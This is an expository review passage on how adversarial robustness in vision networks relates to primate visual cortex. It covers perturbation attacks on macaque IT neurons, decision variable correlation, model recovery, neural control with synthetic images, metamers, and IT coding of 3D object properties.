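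The researchers then gave new networks these preferences without using brain data. Any image is a sum of striped patterns of different widths. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they moved the stripes outside a chosen range of widths to random positions. This destroys the shapes that those stripes form but keeps the total contrast at each width, so only the stripes within the chosen range remain useful for recognising the object.

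Networks trained to rely on the human channel became less robust than the baseline, and stronger training reduced their robustness further. Training on both the human channel and the lowest frequencies also reduced robustness. A preference for low frequencies alone improved robustness slightly at best, although it changed the networks' frequency profiles far more than brain guidance had. The correlation of 0.98 was therefore not causal. The imposed preferences also didn't make the networks group images much more like the brain does.

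These results fit the earlier finding that removing the fine filters from VOneNets does not make them more robust to attack. However, they apply only to preferences learned from altered training images. A fixed blurring filter at the front of a network might work differently. Earlier work reported that such a filter helps, although it also changes the gradients that attackers use.

The researchers suggest that robustness may instead come from how the brain arranges images relative to one another. If all views of a llama lie close together in the network's activity and far from views of other animals, a small perturbation is less likely to move an image across a category boundary.

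### Attacking neurons in IT

If IT's arrangement of images protects recognition, the responses of IT neurons might be expected to stay almost the same under tiny perturbations. Guo and colleagues measured whether they do. For a recording site i with response r_i(x) to image x, they define its sensitivity as the largest change that any perturbation δ within the budget ε can cause:

$$s_i(x,\epsilon)=\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2<\epsilon}\big|r_i(x)-r_i(x+\delta)\big|,\qquad \tilde s_i(\epsilon)=\frac{\mathbb E_x\,[\,s_i(x,\epsilon)\,]}{\sigma_i}$$

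The second formula averages over images and divides by σ_i, the standard deviation of the site's responses to different clean images. If σ_i is 40 spikes per second and the best perturbations shift the site's responses by 20 on average, its normalised sensitivity is 0.5. Dividing by σ_i makes it possible to compare neurons, which respond in spikes per second, with network units, whose values have no physical scale.

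Nobody can compute gradients through a monkey's brain, and random perturbations almost never come near the worst case, because an image can change in so many ways. The researchers therefore attacked a model of the neurons and improved the model every day for six days.

1. They began with an adversarially trained ResNet50 and connected one of its late layers to 21 outputs, one per recording site, using random weights.
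2. For each site and image, projected gradient descent looked for the perturbation that would raise the model's predicted response most and the one that would lower it most. They kept whichever had the larger predicted effect.
3. The monkey viewed the clean and perturbed images in random order during a session of about five hours, each at least twice. On average, 25 minutes separated an image from its perturbed version, so the neurons' tendency to respond less to a recently repeated image is unlikely to explain any difference.
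4. After the session, they trained the whole model on the new recordings, including the weights of the ResNet50. The next day they repeated the process with new images.

The perturbations grew more effective as the model improved. At a budget of 1, the measured change in response increased 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth, while the training data grew from 20,000 samples to 100,000. By the sixth day, the perturbations changed the response much more than random noise of the same size did, or than blending in a little of another photograph.

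Noise in the spike counts could have inflated the result. Two averages for the same image differ by chance, and the absolute value of that difference is always positive, so even a perturbation with no effect would appear to work. Guo and colleagues therefore counted a change as positive if it went in the direction the previous day's model predicted, and as negative if it did not. With this rule, chance differences cancel out on average, and any wrong predictions make the estimate too low.

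The last day's recordings covered 42 images per site at each perturbation budget. The IT sites were slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks, a ResNet50 and a wider version of it. They were about ten times less sensitive than the units just before the decoder in a standard ResNet50, whose responses changed by more than ten times their normal variation. The comparison with the standard ResNet50 fits the usual belief that primate vision is more robust than ordinary networks.

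The comparison favours the neurons, which strengthens the result. The attacks on the networks used exact gradients, with 100 random starts and 250 steps each, so they probably came close to the worst case. The attacks on IT used an imperfect model, so they give only a lower limit on the sites' sensitivity. The main limitation is the small sample of IT, 21 sites in one monkey.

Small perturbations could even reverse a site's preferences. For each site, the researchers found the ImageNet categories that produced the strongest and weakest responses, then perturbed images from the weakest. One site barely responded to dogs, but a perturbation with an L2 size of 2.5 raised its response to the level of its preferred images. Across 17 sites, the average size needed was 4.0. At a size of 10, the perturbed images produced 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for each site's favourite category,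 although they usually did not look like that category.

To test how visible the perturbations were, the researchers showed 50 online participants pairs of images for a tenth of a second each and asked whether the two were identical. With perturbations of size 1, participants were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### From one neuron to the whole population

Guo and colleagues present this as a paradox, since primate vision seems robust but relies on sensitive neurons. They suggest that primate recognition may be less robust than people think, or that something in IT or a later area may correct the errors of single neurons.

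Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, reply that there is no paradox. One would arise only if a few IT neurons carried an object's category, so that disturbing one of them disturbed recognition. If the monkey still recognised the perturbed image of a dog as a dog, which they assume it did, then the category must depend on many neurons together or not be encoded in IT at all. They argue that robust single neurons are neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust system, and that the recordings therefore imply nothing about how robust perception is as a whole.

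A population of neurons can be much more or much less robust than its individual neurons. Suppose a decoder adds up the responses of 100 sites with equal weights, and each site varies independently between images with a standard deviation of σ. The sum then has a standard deviation of 10σ. A perturbation that moves one site by σ moves the sum by only a tenth of its standard deviation, but one that moves every site by just 0.1σ in the same direction moves the sum by a full standard deviation. The population's robustness therefore depends on whether one perturbation can push many neurons in a harmful direction at once, but each perturbation in the experiment was designed for a single site.

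The experiment also did not test recognition. The monkey only had to keep its gaze on a point, and the human participants looked for differences between images without naming the objects. At a perturbation size of 1, people could barely detect any change, so it is very unlikely that the perceived category changed. The perturbations that reversed a site's preference were usually about four times larger, and nobody has measured their effect on what a monkey sees.

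The reply does not affect the measurement itself, which is enough to refute the assumption that IT neurons barely respond to such perturbations. The measurement also limits how much robustness a network can be expected to gain from copying IT. A network whose units became as stable as IT sites would be far more stable than a standard ResNet50 but no more stable than an adversarially trained one. The gains from training on IT recordings are compatible with this, because they were measured against a network with no neural training. If primate vision is much more robust than adversarially trained networks, the reason is probably how the brain combines the responses of its neurons, which a unit-by-unit match would not capture.

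### Comparing choices instead of neurons

Decision variable correlation compares two brains, or a brain and a network, by how strongly their responses to each image favour one category over another. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* takes two categories, such as cars and planes, and finds the weighted sum of each system's activity that best separates them. This sum is the image's decision variable, and the researchers correlate its values between the two systems across images of the same category.

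Suppose four car images have decision variables of 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 in monkey A, and anything above zero counts as a car. In monkey B the values are 1.8, 1.6, 0.9 and 0.7, and in a network they are 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. All three classify every image correctly. But the correlation between the monkeys is 0.97, because both find the same cars easy, while the correlation between monkey A and the network is −1. The calculation needs to stay within one category because, if it mixed cars and planes, any two accurate observers would correlate strongly just by giving high values to cars and low values to planes.

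Before finding the weighted sum, the researchers reduce each population to its 25 main dimensions of variation. They also correct for noise by splitting each population into two halves and dividing the correlation between observers by the correlation between halves of the same observer:

$$\rho_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r_{\text{cross}}}{r_{\text{self}}}$$

Both terms are geometric means over the possible pairs of halves. If r_cross is 0.3 and r_self is 0.6, the corrected value is 0.5.

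The monkeys in this study viewed 3,200 images of objects from eight categories. The average correlation between a monkey and an ordinary ImageNet network was 0.29, compared with 0.57 between the two monkeys. Nine adversarially trained networks had a slightly lower average correlation with the monkeys, 0.27, but averaged 0.69 with one another despite their different architectures. Adversarial training evidently leads networks towards a shared way of telling objects apart that differs from the monkeys' way.

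Robust networks also differ from people in how they categorize images. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 17 robust networks on images designed to make other robust networks disagree. The networks agreed with people's choices between two categories on 67.3% of trials, compared with 81.3% agreement between people.

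The decision variable study also helps to explain some older disagreements. Researchers often compare errors using Cohen's kappa, which measures how often two observers are right or wrong on the same images beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. Kappa has a ceiling that depends on the difference in accuracy, d:

$$\kappa\le\frac{(1-d)^2}{1+d^2}$$

If people classify 90% of a set of sketches correctly and a network 60%, kappa cannot exceed 0.45, however similar their processing is. A bias towards certain answers also affects kappa, but not decision variable correlation. When the researchers used the same well-fitted decoder for every network and monkey, the two measures largely agreed.

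### Alignment scores across 144 networks

In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness: Are More Human-Like Models More Secure?*, a survey presented at a workshop in October 2025, Hoak, Li and McDaniel examined whether any of the common alignment scores predict robustness. They compared the results of 144 networks from Brain-Score's collection on 105 tests with the networks' accuracy under AutoAttack. They used small L∞ budgets, equal to a quarter, a half and one intensity level of an 8-bit image, so that the networks would differ enough to compare.

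They first averaged the tests in each of Brain-Score's three groups. The table shows how much of the variation in robust accuracy each average explains.

| Average score | Budget 0.25/255 | Budget 0.5/255 | Budget 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Behavioural | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Engineering | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

None of the averages predicts robustness well, and at the largest budget none has a statistically significant relation to it. The engineering tests, which measure accuracy on clean and distorted images without comparison to a brain, predicted robustness best at the two smaller budgets.

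Individual tests did better. Among the neural tests, fit to V4 and IT correlated most strongly with robust accuracy at small budgets. At the largest budget, fit to V2 responses to textures was the best neural predictor. Tests based on human brain scans tended to correlate most negatively. In the engineering group, the most consistent predictors were tests of whether a network goes by an object's shape when shape and texture conflict. Behavioural tests often correlated negatively with robustness at the two larger budgets. However, more than a dozen of them measure whether networks make the same errors as people, and such scores can depend heavily on differences in accuracy.

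With 105 tests and three budgets there are 315 correlations, and about 16 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance if no test were related to robustness. Some details also changed between versions of the survey. In an earlier version with 118 networks, Hoak and colleagues listed fit to V1 textures alongside V2 among the strong predictors, and found that neural tests in general had fairly stable, positive correlations with robustness. With 144 networks and a different correlation coefficient, the correlations for neural tests ranged from clearly positive to clearly negative, and only the V2 test stood out at the largest budget. The results for shape were the same in both versions.

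When Hoak and colleagues plotted networks with similar test results close together, the robust networks formed one tight cluster, while many of the fragile ones were widely scattered. They conclude that specific kinds of alignment lead to robustness and that engineers could train for them. But adversarial training could also have produced both the robustness and the shared test results. Their collection includes adversarially trained networks, which the decision variable study found to be unusually similar to one another.

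The survey also had to leave out all seven VOneNets in the collection, the networks that started much of this research, because AutoAttack would not run on them. Hoak and colleagues suggest that earlier work may have overestimated the robustness of these networks, but AutoAttack's failure to run doesn't show whether it did. Dapello and colleagues had averaged the gradients over the noise and shown that more than half of the gain in robustness remained with the noise switched off.

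### How much depends on the measure

Adversarial training seems to make a network more like IT, judging by a comparison Guo and colleagues made to choose a starting model for their experiment. They compared versions of ResNet50 with different adversarial training budgets, using recordings of IT responses to 12,000 ImageNet photographs. They scored each layer by how well it linearly predicted the IT responses, how closely its grouping of images matched IT's, and whether perturbations designed for that layer also changed the responses of IT neurons. The same layer scored best on all three criteria, and it came from the network trained with an L2 budget of 2.

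By contrast, adversarial training did not increase decision variable correlation, and Linsley and colleagues found that it did not improve the fit to face patches. Differences in measure cannot fully explain the disagreement, because linear predictivity gives a favourable result in one study and an unfavourable one in another, while three quite different measures agree when the architecture and images stay the same. The choice of networks and images evidently matters too. Comparing versions of ResNet50 isolates the effect of training, whereas comparing nine robust networks with a mixed group of ordinary ones also includes differences in design.

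Even so, decision variable correlation can disagree with linear predictivity because the two are calculated differently. An encoding model can give a large weight to a faint pattern of activity in a layer if that pattern helps predict a neuron. The decision variable study keeps only the 25 strongest dimensions and chooses weights that separate the categories, without fitting anything to the other observer. A network with IT-like information only in a faint pattern could therefore predict neurons well but differ from the monkeys in which cars it classified easily. The choice of layer is a less likely cause. The study always used the layer just before the output, which could lower scores in general, but Guo and colleagues found that stronger adversarial training moves the most IT-like layer deeper into the network. Using a late layer should therefore have helped the robust networks, if it affected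 the comparison at all.

A more basic reason why fit and robustness can diverge is that fit scores usually compare responses to images that differ greatly, such as a car and a plane or two cars in different positions, while robustness depends on how a network responds to tiny changes in a single image. Suppose a layer gained a unit that responded only to a faint checkerboard pattern found in no photograph. The unit would not respond during the neural test, so the fit score would stay the same. But if later layers gave the unit a large weight, an attacker could change the network's answer for any photograph by adding the checkerboard to it.

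Of the three criteria that Guo and colleagues used, only the transfer of perturbations tests responses to small changes to an image. It also seemed to separate the candidate models more sharply than the other two criteria did.

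## Images made to separate models that predict equally well

Two layers can predict a neuron equally well from different features if those features occur together in the test photographs. For example, a layer with units for hair may predict an IT cell that responds to face outlines, since most faces appear with hair. More photographs of the same kind won't show which feature the cell responds to.

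To find out how serious this problem is, researchers have simulated experiments in which they know the correct model. They have also made images in which features that usually occur together do not.

### A simulated experiment with a known answer

Nobody knows the correct model of IT, so nobody can check whether the network with the best score is correct. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) avoided this problem by replacing the people in an experiment with networks. One network produced the answers, and they tested whether the usual analysis could identify which network it was. Statisticians call this kind of test model recovery.

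The experiment concerned judgements, not neurons. Participants in an earlier online study had looked at three photographs of objects from the THINGS collection and picked the odd one out. Avitan and Golan recorded the last-layer activity of 20 networks for 1,854 of these photographs. With X as a network's table of activity and W as a fitted linear mapping, the similarities between photographs are S = (XW)(XW)ᵀ. The odd one out is the photograph that doesn't belong to the most similar pair, so the probability of choosing a from a, b and c is

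$$p(a)=\frac{e^{S_{bc}/T}}{e^{S_{ab}/T}+e^{S_{ac}/T}+e^{S_{bc}/T}}$$

A higher T makes the choices more random. If b and c have a similarity of 2 and the other two pairs have a similarity of 1, the probability of choosing a is 0.79 when T is 0.5 and 0.58 when T is 1. Avitan and Golan fitted W for each network to 4.5 million human choices. They then set T so that the simulated choices were as variable as human choices, which match the majority choice of other people 67.8% of the time.

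The researchers used each of the 20 networks in turn to produce artificial choices. They then fitted all 20 to those choices from scratch, including the one that had produced them, and compared their predictions for new photographs. They did this 600 times for each size of dataset. Picking a network at random would identify the correct one 5% of the time. With a few thousand choices, the network that had produced them had the best score in fewer than 20% of the simulations. That figure was below 50% with 100,000 choices and below 80% even with 4.2 million.

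The analysis repeatedly chose the same network, a ResNet50 that OpenAI trained to match photographs with captions, for data that other networks had produced. Four of the 20 networks ranked worse than second, on average, at predicting their own data. Giving every network the same number of fitted weights did not improve accuracy, so differences in that number did not cause the mistakes. When Avitan and Golan added ten more networks, the success rate fell to about 70%. Even on the easier task of identifying the type of training that the correct network had received (with labels, without labels or with captions), the analysis was right only 73.7% of the time.

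Much of the difficulty in recovering the correct network comes from the mapping W. Fitting W pulls every network towards the same human judgements, which removes some of the differences that the comparison is supposed to detect. The networks that W changed most were the hardest to recover. A more restricted mapping, such as one weight per unit, made the correct network easier to recover but made every network worse at predicting human choices.

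These percentages do not carry over to neural recordings. Each trial here gives one choice out of three, but a neural experiment measures many continuous responses at once, and Avitan and Golan say their results cannot show how severe the problem is for neurons. The simulation was easier than real research in one respect, because the correct model was always among the candidates, whereas no network on Brain-Score is a fully correct model of a monkey's brain.

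One remedy is to restrict the mapping on biological grounds. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) maps a model to a brain as one would map one animal's brain to another's, and reports that this separates models that match the brain from models that don't. The other remedy is to use controversial stimuli, which are images made so that two models give conflicting answers. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, gives an example in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026). Most digit-recognition models classify ordinary handwritten digits correctly, as people do, so these digits give no reason to prefer one model. Researchers can instead make an ambiguous figure that one model classifies as a 3 and another as a 7, and see which answer people give.

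### How a good predictor can fail at control

Neural control is a harder test of a model than prediction. Researchers use an encoding model to make an image that should raise or lower a neuron's response by a chosen amount, then show the animal the image and measure the response. In *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) use a simplified linear regression to explain why a model that predicts well can still fail at control. Prediction depends on the product of the fitted weights w and the features x of natural images, but control requires changing the features along w itself, and natural images may rarely vary in that direction.

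Two features are enough to see the difference. Suppose the first varies a lot between photographs, with a variance of 1, and the second is a faint, fine-grained pattern with a variance of 0.0001. The two vary independently. The neuron responds only to the first, so its true weights are (1, 0), but the regression returns (1, 5). Across photographs, the correlation between the predicted and true responses is

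$$r=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+5^2\times 0.0001}}\approx 0.999$$

The wrong weight does almost no harm because the second feature barely changes from one photograph to the next. Now suppose an experimenter makes an image by moving one unit in the direction of the fitted weights. That direction is (0.196, 0.981), so

$$\Delta\hat y=1(0.196)+5(0.981)=5.1,\qquad \Delta y=1(0.196)+0(0.981)=0.2$$

The model predicts that the neuron's response will rise by 5.1, but it rises by 0.2. Most of the step was along the second feature, which moved by 98 standard deviations, far beyond anything in a photograph.

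A mistaken weight of 5 is not unusual under these conditions. In ordinary regression, the standard error of a weight is roughly the standard deviation of the response noise divided by the product of the feature's standard deviation and the square root of the number of images. With 800 images and a noise standard deviation of 1, that gives 0.035 for the first weight and 3.5 for the second. A mild ridge penalty would shrink the wrong weight in this example and barely change the right one. But a real layer has thousands of features with variances from large to tiny, and a penalty strong enough to suppress every poorly estimated weight would also shrink some that the neuron depends on. Tuning the penalty on photographs does not help much, because these errors barely affect predictions for photographs.

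Fine detail accounts for little of the variance in natural images, so the models' worst errors tend to occur there. This fits the control experiments that Wang and colleagues set out to explain, in which the models that failed at control tended to add fine-grained patterns that had little effect on the neurons. It also explains why some of these models could still predict which images from other models would work. In the example, a model with the correct weights would change only the first feature. The faulty model would predict the effect of that change perfectly, because its wrong weight matters only when the second feature changes.

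The theory treats features as directly adjustable. In practice, an experimenter can adjust only pixels, and the network determines how much a given pixel change alters each feature. Adversarial training might therefore help with control, since it reduces how much a faint pattern can change a network's features.

### Steering neurons with synthetic images

In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared a standard ResNet50 with an adversarially trained one. They recorded from face patches in the IT cortex of two macaques and fitted encoding models to the responses to 800 photographs. At many sites, the two networks predicted the responses to new photographs almost equally well.

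The researchers then picked the five most reliable sites in each monkey. For each site and network, they turned each of ten photographs into a series of 11 images that the encoding model predicted would suppress the site's response, leave it unchanged or enhance it by graded amounts. They used feature accentuation, which changes a photograph's pixels by following the gradient of the predicted response back through the network. The changes therefore depend on how the whole network computes the prediction, not only on the fitted weights. Each monkey viewed its images the next day.

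The table gives the average correlation, within a series, between the intended and the measured responses.

| Network behind the images | First monkey | Second monkey |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet50 | 0.470 | 0.308 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet50 | 0.855 | 0.711 |

A correlation shows whether the responses rose and fell as intended but not by how much. If the true responses within a series have a standard deviation of s and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of e, the expected correlation is about s/√(s² + e²), which can be turned round:

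$$\frac{s}{e}=\frac{r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

This gives 1.65 for the robust network's images and 0.53 for the standard network's in the first monkey, and 1.01 and 0.32 in the second. If the two sets of images differed only in how strongly they drove the neurons, the robust network's images drove them about three times as strongly in both animals. Noisier recordings alone could then explain the lower correlations in the second monkey.

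*Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also reports that the robust network's images mostly strengthened continuous contours, such as the curves of a face, while the standard network's images mostly altered textures, such as fur. One would expect this difference if the standard network had predicted face cells' responses from the hair and fur that accompany faces.

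The researchers also made controversial stimuli for the neurons, images for which one network predicted strong firing and the other predicted suppression. Only the robust network's predictions correlated positively with the recorded responses, and the result was the same in the second monkey.

The standard network's images may have been at some disadvantage. Its predictions are easier to change, so its images may have needed smaller alterations to reach a target response, and smaller alterations would affect a neuron less. But the test concerns the model's own predictions, and if an encoding model predicts that a slight alteration will double a neuron's firing and the firing hardly changes, the model is wrong about the neuron.

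The evidence so far comes from only ten hand-picked sites in face patches and two versions of one architecture. In *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, Wang (2025) describes a wider comparison of ten networks, with recordings from V3, V4 and the front of IT in five macaques. Most of the networks, though not AlexNet, predicted the responses to photographs about equally well. The adversarially trained ones consistently produced images that controlled the neurons as intended, with correlations above 0.8 at some sites. They included a transformer as well as a ResNet, so the advantage of adversarial training is not limited to ResNet50.

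Prince and colleagues released a preprint on the leading models in August 2026, which the Kempner Institute introduces in *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026). The target responses ran from each neuron's normal range to far beyond it. Reznik and colleagues cite the preprint as showing stronger control with adversarially trained networks than with others. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) altered natural images to change the activity of chosen groups of IT neurons in macaques. Reznik and colleagues cite this study as evidence that images made with robust networks have the intended kind of effect on the primate cortex.

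Wang and colleagues developed the regression theory to explain these experiments, so the experiments do not independently confirm it. The theory could be tested by fitting a standard network to many more photographs. If badly measured weights are the problem, this should improve the network's control of neurons much more than its predictions, which are already good.

The same problem arises in hearing research. *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal Adversarial Robustness* (Skrill, 2025) reports that standard and adversarially trained networks make nearly identical predictions of how the human auditory cortex responds to natural sounds. Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2026) reported that adversarially trained networks predict these responses substantially better than standard ones for sounds on which the two kinds of network disagree.

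### Fragile models of the human visual cortex

Showing synthetic images to monkeys is slow and expensive, but researchers can test the encoding models on a computer without doing so. In *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) attacked models of human brain responses to see how easily the models' predictions change. The data came from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. Each measurement covers a voxel, a small block of tissue containing a very large number of neurons. Four people had viewed the same 1,000 photographs three times each, and the study used responses from three regions, which respond most to faces, bodies and places respectively.

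McNeal and Ratan Murty fitted encoding models from 14 networks, and from several ResNet50s with different amounts of adversarial training. They measured sensitivity much as Guo and colleagues had for IT sites, by searching for the small perturbation that would most change each voxel's predicted response. Most tests limited the perturbation to an L2 norm of 5, a size that pilot data suggested people would not notice. They ran nearly two million of these adversarial attacks.

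The standard networks predicted the brain data about equally well, but small changes to an image easily disrupted the predictions of all of them, in most cases even when the size of the perturbation was limited to 1. In one example, an invisible perturbation to a photograph of a face pushed the predicted response of a face-selective region to the far end of its range. The same perturbation with its pixels shuffled had almost no effect. The adversarially trained networks predicted the brain data about as well, but their predictions were far more stable.

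The models differed much more in this sensitivity than in their predictive scores, so McNeal and Ratan Murty propose it as a better way to choose between them. But these differences don't show which models are more like the brain unless we know how much the brain's own responses change under such perturbations, and nobody scanned people while they viewed the perturbed images. Attacks on IT neurons in monkeys did change their firing, but the neurons were about ten times less sensitive than the units of a standard ResNet50, so the standard models in this study are probably too sensitive as well.

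Whether a perturbation carries over from one model to another is more informative than its size. If two models predicted a region well because both had captured what it responds to, an image alteration that changes one model's prediction should also change the other's. McNeal and Ratan Murty averaged the responses of 50 well-predicted voxels in each region and altered images with a single step along each model's gradient. Perturbations made with standard networks did not transfer across architectures. Those made with adversarially trained networks did affect other models, and they changed the images in ways people could interpret. So the standard networks reached similar scores by relying on different features, and at most one of those sets can be the one the brain region uses.

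### Metamers, or different images with the same activity

An adversarial perturbation exposes a network that responds too strongly to a change people ignore. A network may also fail to respond to changes that people see at once. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues looked for failures of this second kind in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023). A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activity in a chosen layer as some natural image, although the two may look nothing alike to a person. To make one, researchers start from an unrelated image x′ and change its pixels to reduce

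$$\lVert z(x')-z(x)\rVert_2^2$$

where z(x) is the layer's activity for the natural image x. When this distance reaches zero, the layer contains no information that could distinguish the two images, and neither do any later layers that receive their input only from it.

Metamers can expose failures in an encoding model that no choice of weights can fix. An encoding model is a function of the layer's activity, so it has to predict the same response to x and x′. If a neuron responds to the natural image of a dog but not to its metamer, no mapping from that layer, linear or more flexible, can predict both responses correctly. A test with photographs would reveal this only if it happened to contain both images.

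Summarising the 2023 results, Reznik and colleagues report that human recognition of one network's metamers closely tracked recognition by other networks. Other networks also failed to recognise most of the images that people could not recognise. If all the networks ignored the same things, a metamer for one would usually be a metamer for the rest. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems to be peculiar to that network, rather than something it must ignore to learn to recognise objects.

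### Where robust networks part company with people

Robust networks have done better than standard ones in tests on neurons and in tests with people. Reznik and colleagues describe work from 2020 in which Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte made controversial stimuli from small digits and photographs by changing the pixels directly. When a robust network and a standard one disagreed, people tended to agree with the robust one. But when two robust networks disagreed, people often could not recognise anything in the image. Such images are a weak test of how a network separates two categories, because it was not trained to handle images that show nothing recognisable.

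To get recognisable images, Reznik and colleagues searched through the output of BigGAN, a network that generates pictures of ImageNet categories. It turns a list of numbers u into an image x(u). For two classifiers f_θ and f_φ and two categories A and B, the search looked for the u that minimises

$$\mathcal L(u)=-\log f_\theta\big(A\mid x(u)\big)-\log f_\phi\big(B\mid x(u)\big)$$

This loss is low only if the first classifier gives a high probability to A and the second gives a high probability to B. The search generated batches of candidate images, kept the numbers that gave the lowest loss and varied them. It used no gradients, so misleading gradients would not have protected a network.

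The four classifiers, two convolutional networks and two transformers, were among the most robust available for ImageNet. All were adversarially trained with an L∞ budget of 4/255. For each of the six possible pairs of classifiers, the researchers made three images for each of 56 combinations of categories, such as lion and garbage truck, for a total of 1,008 images. Sixty people each judged 168 images by choosing between the two categories, so ten people judged each image.

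| Who is compared with an individual person | Agreement |
|---|---|
| The four classifiers, on images made to target them | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| The majority of the other nine people, on the same images | 85.0% to 86.8% |
| The four classifiers, on images made to target the others | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 other robust networks, on all the images (average) | 67.3% |
| Another individual person, on all the images (average) | 81.3% |

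The way the researchers selected the images largely fixes the figures in the first row. On every image, one classifier of the pair favours A and the other favours B, so a person who has to choose A or B agrees with exactly one of them. The two scores for a pair must therefore add up to 100%, and the average over all four classifiers must be 50%, however human their vision is. That average is not evidence that robust networks do no better than chance.

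Any one of the classifiers could have scored well despite the way the images were selected. If one had matched people closely, it would have agreed with them on about 86% of the images that targeted it, and the other three would have averaged about 38%. Reznik and colleagues confirmed with simulated participants that a classifier could reach 85% to 88%. In the real data no classifier stood out, and people did not agree significantly more often with one classifier than with the other in any of the six pairs. The four are therefore about equally far from human judgement on these images, but the 50% figure does not measure how far.

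The same reasoning applies to the images that all ten people put in the same category. Agreement with the targeted classifiers was still only 45% to 55% on these images, which looks even worse for the classifiers, but at most one classifier of each pair can be right about any of them.

The classifiers do slightly better when confidence is taken into account. The researchers compared how strongly each classifier favoured its category with how certain people were of theirs, and scored the agreement from −1 to 1. The two convolutional networks had small scores, 0.10 and 0.15, that were reliably above zero, while the two transformers' scores were not.

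The comparison with the 17 other networks is fairer because the search targeted neither them nor the people. Comparing a network with one person is also better than comparing it with a majority vote, because a vote averages out individual quirks. Measured this way, the gap is 14 percentage points, and even the best of the 17, at 73.2%, agreed with people less often than people agreed with one another. The networks agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, so they do not share a single non-human way of classifying these images.

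The selection of images probably still affects the results. For every image whose category people agree on, at least one robust classifier chooses a different category. Other robust networks with similar training may make some of the same mistakes, which would lower their scores. The 67.3% is therefore not an estimate of how often robust networks agree with people about ordinary photographs. The figures also do not show that human vision is free of such weaknesses. Kriegeskorte has suggested that each person may have their own blind spots, which stay hidden because nobody can run this kind of search on an individual's brain.

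Among the 17 networks, those that were more accurate under attack did not agree with people more. Seventeen networks are too few to rule out a moderate relation, but there is good reason not to expect a strong one. Adversarial training at 4/255 teaches a network how to classify images within four intensity steps of a training photograph. The generated images had no such limit, and the training does not directly teach a network where to put the boundary between lions and golden retrievers in images far from any photograph.

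## What IT neurons and networks carry about objects in the world

Even a network that matched IT perfectly would represent solid objects only if IT does, and a network that matches IT imperfectly might reproduce everything except IT's representation of solid objects. So it matters whether IT activity carries information about distal properties, and whether networks score well because they predict that part of the activity.

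### Position, size and pose

The primate brain keeps information about an object's position, size and pose on the way to IT, although a visual system could discard it and still recognise the object. Hong, Yamins and colleagues (2016), in *Explicit information for category-orthogonal object properties increases along the ventral stream*, studied properties that can vary while an object's category stays the same, including position, scale, pose, perimeter and aspect ratio. They measured how well a weighted sum of neural responses could recover each property, whereas an encoding model predicts a neuron's response from an image. The estimates improved along the ventral stream and reached human levels in IT. Even position, which researchers often treat as a low-level feature, was easier to read out from IT than from earlier areas. V1 must already carry this information, but mixed with everything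 else in the image.

Not all of these properties are distal, though. Perimeter, aspect ratio and position in the image describe the outline on the retina, and they can change when the eye or the head moves. Size is ambiguous. An object of width S at distance D covers a visual angle of

$$\theta=2\arctan\!\left(\frac{S}{2D}\right)$$

so a head 10 centimetres wide at half a metre and a head 20 centimetres wide at one metre both cover about 11 degrees. A readout of size in the image can't tell them apart.

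Khandhadia, Murphy and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding of 3D physical dimensions by face-selective cortical neurons*, separated physical size from retinal size. They showed each eye a slightly different view of a computer-generated macaque to create an impression of depth, which let them vary the animal's physical size and distance independently. Neurons in a face-selective region of IT responded strongly to differences in physical size. To do this, a neuron has to combine the size of the retinal image with information about distance, as size constancy requires. Most networks on Brain-Score receive one flat image, so they cannot use the difference between the two eyes' views. The benchmark's photographs and renderings are also flat, so they offer little test of whether a network matches this part of IT's behaviour.

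### Solid shape, lighting and viewpoint

The evidence on three-dimensional shape is more mixed. *Neural dynamics of feedforward and feedback processing in figure-ground segregation*, a modelling paper that reviews the recordings, reports that Yamane and colleagues (2008) found IT neurons whose shape tuning persisted when shading and other low-level features changed. The tuning became less specific when depth cues were removed, which suggests that these neurons respond to solid shape and not only to an outline. The paper also describes IT neurons that respond selectively to line drawings, and others with consistent tuning to flat caricatures of solid shapes. It concludes that IT probably encodes both flat and solid shape, and leaves open which is more basic.

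Some sensitivity to solid shape appears before IT. Arcizet, Jouffrais and Girard (2009), in *Coding of shape from shading in area V4 of the macaque monkey*, showed monkeys eight solid shapes, each lit from above, below, the left and the right, along with flat control images. V4 neurons were broadly selective for both the shape and the direction of the light, and the two selectivities were correlated. The neurons therefore seem to carry information about shape and lighting together, rather than showing perfect shape constancy, which would mean responding to a given solid the same way under all four lights. This combined information might help later areas separate the effects of shape and lighting on shading.

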